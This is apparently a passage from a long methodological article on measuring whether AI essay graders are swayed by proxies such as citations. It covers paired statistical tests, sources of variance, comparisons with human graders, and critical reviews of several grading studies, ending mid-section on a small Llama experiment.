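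$$\hat{d} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 0.06$$

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{32 - 0.72}}{200} = 0.028$$

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.8 percentage points, or about 0.5 to 11.5 points. If the same two error rates had come from two separate groups of 200 essays, the interval would have been wider, from −1.0 to 13.0 points. Grading the same essays in both conditions narrows the interval because an essay that is hard to judge in one condition is usually hard in the other.

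McNemar's test measures how surprising a split of 22 to 10 would be if the weight made no difference. Each of the 32 changes would then be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact version adds up the probabilities of splits at least this uneven:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{32}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{32} = 0.0501$$

This p-value rounds to 0.050 but is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the interval excludes zero. The two results differ because the exact test is overly conservative. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 0.0150, and gives $p = 0.035$.

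Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated each version's false alarm rate across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With a threshold of 5%, the rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, so it is the better choice, but the lecturer has to choose it before seeing the data. With either version, the evidence is modest, and the true rise could be tiny or could nearly double the error rate.

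If 800 essays gave the same percentages, the standard error would halve and the interval would run from 3.3 to 8.7 points. An experiment can also be too small to detect a real effect. If the true rise is 6 points and 16% of verdicts change, 200 essays give only about a 56% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 350 essays.

### More essays or more runs

Grading the same 200 essays four times isn't equivalent to grading 800. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Applied to the difference between two conditions, with $N$ essays and $K$ runs per essay, the standard error is:

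$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}/K}{N}}$$

More runs shrink only the second term, while more essays shrink both. To estimate the second term, the lecturer can repeat the neutral condition and see how many verdicts change. Suppose 8% do, and the weighted condition is equally noisy. Then $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is 0.08 out of a total variance of 0.156, which leaves 0.076 for differences between essays. If the average rise stays at 6 points, the intervals are:

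| Design | Gradings per condition | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 essays, 1 run | 200 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| 200 essays, 5 runs | 1,000 | 1.8 to 10.2 |
| 200 essays, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 2.2 to 9.8 |
| 800 essays, 1 run | 800 | 3.3 to 8.7 |

Even unlimited runs would be less informative than 600 new essays. But essays with expert labels are expensive, so a few extra runs may still be worthwhile.

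Wang found larger gains from repetition in tests of models' own answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, without pairing or averaging, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Using both reduced the required difference to 2–4 points. Grading probably benefits less from repetition, because a verdict on a fixed essay has less room to vary than a newly written program.

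All this assumes the lecturer wants to know about essays in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the lecturer cares only about this year's 200 essays, differences between essays add no uncertainty, and enough runs would determine the effect almost exactly.

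### Wordings and model versions

Neither more essays nor more runs can correct for an unusual prompt. Messing used five wordings of a prompt to have three model evaluators score pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Messing then simulated studies that each used one evaluator and one wording, and calculated a 95% interval for each study. The true value was the average score over all the evaluators and wordings. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed each interval around the result for one evaluator and one wording.

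| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Essays | More essays |
| Repeated runs | More runs or more essays |
| Prompt wordings | More wordings |
| Model versions | Keeping one version throughout, or testing each version separately |

In a second example, Messing used 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Using three wordings and three evaluators instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only a further 5%. Averaging over evaluators makes sense for a safety score, but the lecturer wants to know about one evaluator, so other models belong in separate experiments.

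How much the wording of the grading instructions matters depends on the models. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-32B agreed with reference labels on 3,771 records. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points, but this effect didn't carry over consistently to a second pair of models. Individual verdicts may have changed with temperature more than the 0.6 points suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average.

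### A pre-registered audit of twelve models

Sunkavalli's study of essay grading measured several of these sources together. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. The study used 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained people. Twelve models graded the Brazilian essays and eleven graded the English ones, three times each. The study cost about $460.

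The models differed in severity, meaning how high or low they marked on average. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below. Correlation alone would not have revealed these differences, because the correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the average marks of the two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most and least severe models was 15% to 33%.

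Sunkavalli divided the variation in the Brazilian marks by source:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Models' severity | 16.7% |
| Models' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated gradings | 7.8% |
| Essay topics | 3.5% |
| Models' severity on particular topics | 1.0% |

Averaging three gradings removes two-thirds of the 7.8%, which reduces the total variation by only about 5%. Nine models reached the study's standard for reliability (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) with a single grading, and the other three needed two. The models did much worse on accuracy. Sunkavalli had predicted that the best model would be at least as close to one trained marker as the other marker was, but it was on only one of four sets of English essays.

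All five comparisons between older and newer models showed a change in severity:

| Change of model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every model grade the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. A later analysis found that having both versions of a model grade 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, a 19-point shift, would need about 100 essays. The model's severity affects the lecturer's comparison less, because the same version grades both conditions.

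The halo result changed with the comparison group. The planned analysis suggested that the models showed more halo than people, but it compared models grading Brazilian essays with people grading English ones. When the models graded the English essays on the same traits as the people, none showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

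Correcting a model's severity helps, but not enough to make its marks safe to use alone. Adjusting each model's average to match 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite at first failed 56% of all the essays even though people had passed them. The adjustment cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that people had failed.

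The Brazilian marks came from online correction services that don't identify their markers, so the differences between models are more certain than how far each model is from a human standard. The paper is a single-author preprint, and no one independent of the study has confirmed when its plan was fixed. But it reports its failed predictions prominently, which is a good reason to take its other results seriously.

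### Consistent but wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested more directly whether a consistent evaluator is also accurate. An old, very small model, GPT-2, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people rated the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small models graded each answer three times with the same rubric:

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
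| Gave the same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human rating | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama gave the same mark more often but was less accurate. If the lecturer averaged its three marks, the result would still be about 23 points too high. Tiwari doesn't report the temperature, and a low setting could explain much of its consistency. The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is surprisingly high for open-ended answers. Tiwari takes this as evidence of a solid reference, but it would be worth checking that the people worked independently.

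Norman and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger study, with about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it chose one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased evaluator would choose it 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favored position about 62.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, however, had almost no position bias.

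An evaluator can also be too stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether evaluators kept their verdicts after irrelevant edits and changed them after small edits that mattered. Among evaluators that scored at least 0.90 for stability, stability was 0.945 but responsiveness was only 0.319. The lecturer needs the flawed versions of the essays to test responsiveness, because repeated runs don't measure it.

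### When the essays aren't independent

The 200-essay calculation assumes the essays are unrelated. If they were four versions each of 50 essays, versions of the same essay would tend to succeed or fail together, so each result would add less information, as in a panel of models with correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between the four versions' results, the variance of the average rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the interval widens from (0.5, 11.5) to (−1.6, 13.6) points.

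Averaging the four versions of each essay first would solve this problem. A mixed-effects model becomes necessary when the design also includes several wordings or an uneven number of gradings. A basic version for essay $i$ and wording $v$ is:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{wrong}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + (a_i + b_iW) + (g_v + h_vW)$$

The logit converts a probability into log-odds, and $W$ is 1 when citations carry weight and 0 when they don't. $\beta_1$ is the average effect of the weight. The term $a_i$ allows some essays to be harder to judge than others, and $b_i$ allows the weight to matter more for some essays than others. The terms $g_v$ and $h_v$ do the same for wordings. Leaving out $b_i$ and $h_v$ would treat the effect as the same for every essay and wording, which would usually make the interval too narrow.

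Such a model can also show where the variation comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, describes two sets of questions, one about data in simple tables and one about logical fallacies, on which models averaged about 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Running each question more times would therefore help more with the fallacy set, while adding questions would help more with the table set.

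With only two or three wordings, a mixed-effects model can't reliably estimate how much wordings vary in general, so it is better to report the effect for each wording.

### Testing four proxies

The court-case rubric had four candidate proxies: references, quotations, layout and reliance on one source. If none of them affects the evaluator and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a threshold of 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. At that threshold the 200-essay result is no longer significant, even with its mid-p value of 0.035, while the 800-essay result would easily be significant. Detecting a 6-point rise with 80% probability now takes about 490 essays instead of 350.

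Holm's method gives the same protection as the simple correction and misses fewer real effects. With four tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.035 and 0.40, two results are significant under Holm's method and only one under the simple correction.

Sunkavalli's audit shows how easily a large search produces apparent findings. Correcting for severity reversed the ranking of 16 of the 66 pairs of models. But the largest reversal was 0.029 on the study's scale of agreement, and random reshuffling showed that it would have to exceed 0.107 to be convincing.

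### Showing that an effect is negligible

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the weight has no effect, because the experiment may be too small to detect one. To show that an effect is negligible, the lecturer has to decide in advance how large a rise would matter, for example 3 points. An equivalence test then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.

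Sunkavalli used this method to test whether agreement with human marks stayed the same under a new model version, treating changes within ±0.02 on a version of kappa as too small to matter. For the change from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030. It included zero, so there was no clear change, but it also passed the upper limit, so agreement may have risen enough to matter. For the change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the interval ran from −0.021 to −0.001, so agreement had probably fallen, but perhaps by too little to matter.

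In the lecturer's experiment, suppose that out of 200 essays, 16 verdicts became wrong when citations carried weight and another 16 became right. The difference is zero, but its 90% interval is −4.7 to +4.7 points, which is too wide to rule out a 3-point rise. With 800 essays and the same percentages, the interval would be −2.3 to +2.3, and the effect would count as negligible. An unlucky sample could fail the test even if the true effect were zero, so an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,500 essays. A limit of 5 points would reduce that to about 550, but the lecturer would have to accept five extra wrong verdicts in every hundred essays as negligible.

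## Comparing the model with human evaluators under the same limits

In the 200-essay example, the model's wrong content verdicts rose from 12% to 18% when citations carried weight. This could be a weakness of the model, or it could happen to anyone who grades with this rubric. To find out, the lecturer needs people to grade the same essays in both conditions, with the same information and similar limits.

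### What people and the model should share

| What to match | How |
|---|---|
| Texts | People and the model grade the same versions, with the same formatting |
| Criteria | Both get the same rubric, questions and worked examples |
| Sources | Both can look up Mill's book, or neither can |
| Time | People have a fixed time per essay, and the model has a fixed reasoning setting |
| Feedback | Neither learns whether earlier verdicts were right |
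| Consultation | Each person works alone, and the model grades each essay in a separate request |

Worked examples are easy to overlook. In the study of essays by students of Chinese, Hua and colleagues showed the models sample essays with scores, some of them given by one of the two human raters in the comparison. This could have made the models score like that rater, but GPT-4o's scores show no sign of it. Its agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.86 with that rater and 0.90 with the other, while the two raters' agreement with each other was 0.87. These differences mean little with only 30 essays.

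Rules about sources can't make the model and the human evaluators fully equal either. A large model's training data almost certainly includes Mill's *On Liberty* and many commentaries on it, while a teaching assistant may have read the book once, years ago.

Some human limits have no equivalent for a model. A model doesn't tire, so if each essay is sent in a separate request, it grades the two-hundredth in the same way as the first. It also processes the whole essay whatever its settings. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes for a 2,000-word essay, and with a five-minute limit has to skip parts of it. Lowering the model's reasoning setting is more like making a person decide quickly after reading everything.

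The lecturer can't remove this difference but can measure how much it matters by giving some people five minutes per essay and others fifteen. If only the people with five minutes make more mistakes when citations carry weight, haste probably explains the rise in human errors, though it would be a poor explanation of the rise in the model's errors.

### No one should see an essay twice

The model can grade an essay again without memory of the first grading. A person would remember the essay and probably repeat the first verdict, which would hide any effect of the weight. Someone who saw two versions of the same essay might also guess that the experiment was about citations.

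With ten graders, the lecturer could give each person 20 essays to grade in the neutral condition and 20 different essays to grade with citations weighted. Each of the 200 essays then gets one human verdict in each condition, from two different people. Because everyone grades in both conditions, most of the effect of a harsh grader cancels out when the conditions are compared. Half of the graders should start with the neutral condition and half with the weighted one, preferably doing the two on separate days, because people who have just learned that citations earn marks may keep looking for them.

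Each person's batch should also have a similar mix of good and bad essays. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* analyzed 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland and found that they judged an essay more harshly when the essays around it were better. Uneven batches would affect only the human results, because the model grades each essay in a separate request.

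The trainee teachers also showed a halo effect, in that an essay's language and content influenced their judgments of its other qualities. So if a model gives higher content marks to essays with more citations, it may be making a mistake that people make too.

### Tired and hurried graders

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four work schedules, which differed in how long people scored per day and how long they worked without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 spoken answers from the TOEFL, a test of English, including 5,446 that already had "true" scores to check the raters' scores against.

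Raters with shorter shifts or sessions were, on average, more productive, accurate and consistent. Those who worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions did best. Fatigue made raters somewhat worse, but accuracy was high overall.

The experiment is good evidence that working hours affect accuracy, at least for spoken answers. But Ling and colleagues didn't vary the weight of a proxy, so we don't know whether tired people rely more on proxies such as citations. The lecturer could test this by having two groups grade both in one long session and in several short ones, with each group starting with a different format.

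Fatigue can also be mistaken for an effect of the weight. Suppose people get 12% of content verdicts wrong in the first half of a session and 18% in the second, whatever the rubric. If everyone starts with the neutral condition, weighting citations will seem to add 6 percentage points to the error rate. ETS (2013), which runs the TOEFL, describes a related problem called rater drift, in which people apply criteria inconsistently over time. Varying the order of conditions between people protects against both.

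The evidence on haste is weaker. The trainee teachers judged more accurately when they spent more time and switched between essays more often, but they chose how much time to spend, so the slower ones may have just been more careful. Onscreen marking software can record the time spent on each essay, and *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) uses such records to study halo. The lecturer could use recorded times to check whether people used the time they had, but would need to set a time limit to find out how haste affects their judgments.

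### Experts with time, or assistants in a hurry

The choice of people determines which question the comparison answers:

| Who grades | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Experts with plenty of time | How far the model is from careful grading |
| Teaching assistants with their usual time | Whether the model would do worse than the people it might replace |
| Non-experts with little time | Whether the model does better than people who may not be able to judge the content |

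A model that errs on 18% of essays would look bad next to experts who err on 4% and fine next to assistants who also err on 18%. Both comparisons could be fair, but the comparison with assistants should matter more to a lecturer deciding whether to use the model.

The choice of human graders also affects whether their errors or the model's seem to rise more. Graders who can't tell whether an essay gets Mill right may rely heavily on its citations once citations count towards the grade. Compared with them, a model whose errors rise a lot could look resistant to the proxy. The lecturer therefore has to choose the graders before seeing any results.

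Experts who wrote the labels can't also serve as the comparison group, because their judgments would be compared with their own labels. Experience is also a poor substitute for measured accuracy, since the trainee teachers who reported more experience of assessing texts tended to be less accurate.

### Whose errors rise more

Suppose the lecturer recruits ten teaching assistants and gets these content verdicts on the 200 essays:

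| | Right with citations weighted | Wrong with citations weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the neutral condition | 150 | 20 |
| Wrong in the neutral condition | 14 | 16 |

The assistants were wrong on 30 essays (15%) in the neutral condition and on 36 (18%) with citations weighted. Their errors rose by 3 points and the model's by 6. The claim that weighting citations harms the model more than people depends on the difference between these two differences:

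$$D = (e_c - e_0)_{\text{model}} - (e_c - e_0)_{\text{people}} = 6 - 3 = 3 \text{ points}$$

As before, $e_0$ and $e_c$ are the error rates in the neutral and weighted conditions. The standard error of the model's rise was 2.8 points. The same formula gives 2.9 for people:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{people}} = \frac{\sqrt{20 + 14 - 6^2/200}}{200} = 0.029$$

If the two rises are independent, their variances add:

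$$\text{SE}_D = \sqrt{2.8^2 + 2.9^2} \approx 4.0 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for $D$ is therefore 3 ± 7.9, or about −5 to 11 points. The model may be much more sensitive to the weight than people are, or somewhat less sensitive. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the model amplifies the error, nor does it show that the two are equally sensitive.

Only the interval for $D$ tests whether the model's rise differs from people's. The interval for the model's rise is 0.5 to 11.5 points, which excludes zero, while the interval for people's rise is −2.7 to 8.7, which includes it. This doesn't show that the weight affects the model but not people, since the two intervals overlap from 0.5 to 8.7 points.

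If the true difference is 3 points, this test needs about 2,800 essays for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 350 for the model's own 6-point rise. Each essay needs two human verdicts, so at ten minutes per verdict the human grading would take more than 900 hours. A lecturer who doesn't have that much grading time available should probably drop the third claim and report only the model's own rise.

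The estimate can be slightly more precise if the same essays mislead both the model and people. With a correlation of 0.3 between their changes, the interval would be −3.6 to 9.6. To gain this precision, the lecturer would subtract the human change from the model's change on each essay and analyze the 200 differences.

Differences between people widen the interval. If the true rise varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 6 points, the original interval grows only slightly with ten graders, running from −5.7 to 11.7. With two graders, it would run from at least −8.5 to 14.5, because one unusual person can shift the human average by several points. Having ten people grade 40 essays each is therefore better than having two people grade 200 each.

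One model verdict should also be compared with one human verdict. If three people each err on 15% of essays and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote errs on only 6%. Comparing that vote with a single run of the model would greatly overstate the accuracy of the assistants who would do the grading.

The result can also depend on whether the rise in errors is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. In the earlier example, the model's errors rose from 10 in 100 to 18, and people's rose from 15 to 25. The model's rise was smaller in points (8 against 10) but larger in proportion (80% against 67%). Points are the better measure for the lecturer, because each one means another student in a hundred gets a wrong verdict.

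In the 200-essay example, the model and the assistants are each wrong on 18% of essays when citations carry weight, so neither is clearly the better judge of content under the existing rubric. The model appears to do better only when citations don't count, with an error rate of 12% against the assistants' 15%.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

People tested automatic graders with misleading texts long before language models could mark essays. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited experts to write essays that would fool e-rater, a program that scored essays for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The experts came from writing, linguistics, language testing and software, according to a bibliography by NCTE, the American association of English teachers. The researchers compared e-rater's scores with those of trained human readers and concluded that e-rater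 might fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only grader in a high-stakes test.

One successful trick was repetition. In a short later account, *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions of the program flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters.

The experiment shows that e-rater had exploitable weaknesses, but not how often they affected ordinary students. It also couldn't show that people were harder to fool, because the human scores were the standard used to judge e-rater. A fair comparison would need some of the challengers to write essays designed to fool human graders, and independent judges to decide what score each essay deserved.

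An earlier study, *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000), compared e-rater's scores and human scores with indicators from outside the test, rather than using human scores as the standard. The correlations were modest and roughly similar for e-rater and people. The two studies don't conflict, because a grader can do about as well as people on ordinary essays and still fail badly on essays that exploit its proxies. Good results on ordinary essays are therefore weak evidence that a grader will score accurately when students know how it works.

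### Model and human preferences on matched pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closer to a fair comparison, because models and people judged the same matched pairs. It tested five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used RATE's rewrites to make 100 pairs of answers, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

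For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the answer with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

The model's skew is the share of pairs in which it prefers the answer with more of the feature, and the human skew is the average of $h_i$. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree.

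The study tested four reward models, which score each answer separately, and three model evaluators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which read both answers and choose one. It is easy to confuse their results:

| Feature | Type of model | Models' skew | People's skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Reward models | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | Reward models | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Model evaluators | 75–85% | About 50% |

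The study's main figure, a conflict with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, also concerns the reward models. These models didn't favor sycophantic answers as the evaluators did, and chose them slightly less often than people did. All three model evaluators are now old, so the sycophancy result may not apply to current ones.

Evaluators with similar skews can still disagree on many pairs. The reward models' skew on sycophancy was close to people's, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs and on more than half of the jargon pairs. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, the skews in the table would have produced disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices about jargon were almost useless for predicting people's.

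### How reliable was the human majority?

The people in this study often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Average agreement on length was 71.9%, which means that only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Random votes between two options would be unanimous 25% of the time, though people could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. The majority on length must often have depended on which three people judged the pair.

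Across the five features, individual people disagreed with the majority in about 22% of their judgments, well below the reward models' 39.4%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each person's own vote helped form the majority and the 22% leaves out pairs without a clear winner. A fairer test would compare both the model and a fourth person with the majority of the other three.

Ties may also have exaggerated the conflict. The researchers set $h_i$ to 0 whenever the majority doesn't favor the answer with more of the feature, so a tie counts as a preference for the other answer. On sycophancy, 15 of the 100 pairs ended in a tie or a split vote.

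The human and model evaluators also worked under different conditions. For four of the features, the human judges were paid workers in the US and UK, who had three or four minutes. They were told to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their choices in detail. The model evaluators only had to choose the better answer and then briefly justify the choice. For vagueness, the researchers judged the answers themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They may have been good judges, but they also knew what the study was about.

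Neither the models nor the people had a rubric, so a preference for longer answers isn't an error in applying one. The study also had no condition that gave length a stated weight. Its results are good evidence that these models favored some features more than people did, but they can't show whether giving weight to a proxy harms a model's judgment more than a person's.

Some of the models' preferences may have come from people. The researchers examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers was structured, people had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. A reward model could easily learn to prefer structure from such data, even if people had chosen those answers for other reasons.

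The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples in which an answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. On length, their preference for the longer answer fell by 15.2 points, but they did not clearly get better at choosing the answers people preferred. Their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

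### Marks from three universities

Corsi and colleagues used real coursework and exams instead of constructed pairs. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked. They tried 27 prompts, which combined three amounts of rubric detail, three levels of information about the usual distribution of grades and three scoring procedures. They chose the best prompt for each model on a fifth of the assignments and tested it on the other 608.

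All three models gave marks in a narrow range around 61. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. Work that people had marked below 50 got almost 12 points too many, and first-class work (70 and above) got almost 12 too few. Warning the models about this tendency didn't make any of them more accurate.

Some of this gap would appear even with a second human marker. If two markers use the same spread of marks and their marks have a correlation of $r$, a 10-point difference in one person's marks predicts a difference of $10r$ points in the other's. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies of UK university marking in which the correlations between markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, which would predict a difference of 4.7 to 9.3 points. The models should be compared with that range rather than with 10 points, though they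 still compress marks more than it predicts. Standard deviations are more direct evidence of compression, and the models' were only 46% to 83% of the human markers'.

The same older correlations are a benchmark for the models' agreement with people. At Cambridge, the best single model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67, within the human range. At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, the best single models reached 0.43 and 0.46, slightly below that range. But these universities' own markers may agree more or less than the markers in the older studies did. Corsi and colleagues couldn't check this because each assignment had only one final human mark.

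The lack of a second mark also makes the models' shared errors hard to interpret. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias, and the compression is good evidence that they do. But if a tired marker gives a good essay 55 and all three models give it 63, the study counts three errors in the same direction, although the marker made the mistake. A second mark from someone who hadn't seen the first could help settle such cases.

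The staff and the models also worked with different information. Staff marked against their university's published criteria, while the best prompts for Claude and Gemini left out the rubric and supplied the usual distribution of grades instead. The full rubric didn't make any of the models more accurate, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Choosing the most accurate prompt is a reasonable way to find each model's best performance, but it doesn't show how staff and models compare when they apply the same criteria.

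### Why the surface features don't settle it

At two of the three universities, most surface features of the writing were more strongly related to machine marks than to human ones. Corsi and colleagues grouped the 33 features into six dimensions, such as length and richness of vocabulary. Together, these dimensions and the university explained 32% to 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. One dimension, sentence complexity and readability, predicted the average machine mark but had no detectable relationship with the human mark.

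One possible reason is that human marks are noisier, and noise weakens every correlation. If a mark has reliability $\rho$, the share of variation that the features explain shrinks by that factor:

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \rho \times R^2_{\text{without noise}}$$

The correlation between two markers is a rough estimate of $\rho$. Corsi and colleagues cite values as low as 0.47, which would make the human figure without noise 11.1 / 0.47, or about 24%. That is still well below the models' 32% to 36.5%, so noise probably explains only part of the difference.

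Even so, these correlations don't show that complex sentences caused the higher marks. Students who write complex sentences may also make subtler arguments. If the models rewarded the arguments and ignored sentence complexity, their marks would still rise with it. Human evaluators might have missed some of those arguments or rewarded other things, such as knowledge of the course material. Statistical adjustment can't solve this problem unless someone has also measured the quality of the arguments.

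To isolate the effect of sentence complexity, the models and new human markers would have to grade matched versions of each assignment that make the same argument in simpler and more complex sentences.

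## A small published experiment, checked step by step

The citation counts for essays A and B came from a real experiment. *An Experiment on LLM Evaluation, Proxy Judgment, and Hallucination Assessment Under Constraint* tested whether models make more grading errors when the criteria reward proxies, and concluded that they do. The experiment is unreviewed and very small, and its models are now old, so it isn't evidence about current ones. But the post includes the texts, system prompts and models' answers, so anyone can check it, which makes it a good exercise in judging a test.

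The same experiment appears on the newsletter site Substack as *When Evaluation Fails*, by normaldood. The copy on the forum LessWrong has an automated-rejection notice. LessWrong doesn't let first-time writers submit any model-written text, and it automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold in its software for detecting such text. The notice doesn't show that a model wrote the post or that the results are wrong.

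Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that people have adopted model evaluators faster than anyone has examined their reliability and validity.

### Four single-proxy tests and a combined one

The experiment uses four versions of a short student-style summary of *R. v. Ahmad*, a Canadian drug case. Submission A has seven sections, each headed by a question from the assignment. Submission B has the same sentences in three paragraphs, with no headings and fewer citations. Submissions A4 and B4 add a sentence about the evidence, with a reference to an outside source.

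normaldood used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from 2024, as the evaluator and ran it offline at a temperature of 0.3. Each of the first four tests named one proxy from the audit of the court-case rubric. The prompt asked which submission would probably get a higher grade because of that proxy, or a lower grade in the outside-source test. normaldood gave Llama neither the rubric nor the court document that the submissions summarize. In a fifth test, Llama evaluated the "credibility and soundness" of A4 and B4, and normaldood gave Grok 4 the same task as a side check.

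The post doesn't list correct answers, but most of them follow from the texts in its annex:

| Test | Do the texts differ in the proxy? | Llama's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One section per question | Yes | A | A |
| More citations | Yes, 8 and 5 | A | A in total, B per paragraph |
| More quotations | No, 4 each | A | Roughly equal |
| Outside source (lower grade) | No, the same one in each | A4 | Neither |
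| Combined test | The prompt names no proxy | 6/10 for both | Nobody set one |

Llama actually answered "Submission 1" in all four single-proxy tests, and the annex lists A or A4 first each time.

### The miscount

The clearest finding is that Llama miscounted the citations and paragraphs in both submissions. Submission A has 8 citations in 7 paragraphs, but Llama reported 7 in 6. Submission B has 5 citations in 3 paragraphs, but Llama reported 6 in 6. The texts in the annex confirm normaldood's counts.

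The post's suggestion that a model and a professor may define a citation differently hardly explains these numbers. Every citation in the two submissions refers to the same document and gives a page number. Counting each place where a reference appears gives 8 and 5, whether or not page numbers are required, and counting different works gives 1 and 1, so none of these rules produces 7 and 6.

Llama may have missed one section of Submission A, since omitting any section except the first leaves exactly 7 citations in 6 paragraphs. That single mistake would explain both wrong numbers for A. No equally simple mistake explains the count of six paragraphs for B.

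The post also claims that Llama "probably decided first, then miscounted to justify". One answer can't show this, because an evaluator that miscounted first and then decided could have written the same words.

Llama's choice of A was defensible despite the miscount, because the prompt's criterion was the "frequency or density" of citations and A has more in total. Choosing B would also have been defensible, since it has more per paragraph (1.7 against 1.1).

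### Looking for a difference that wasn't there

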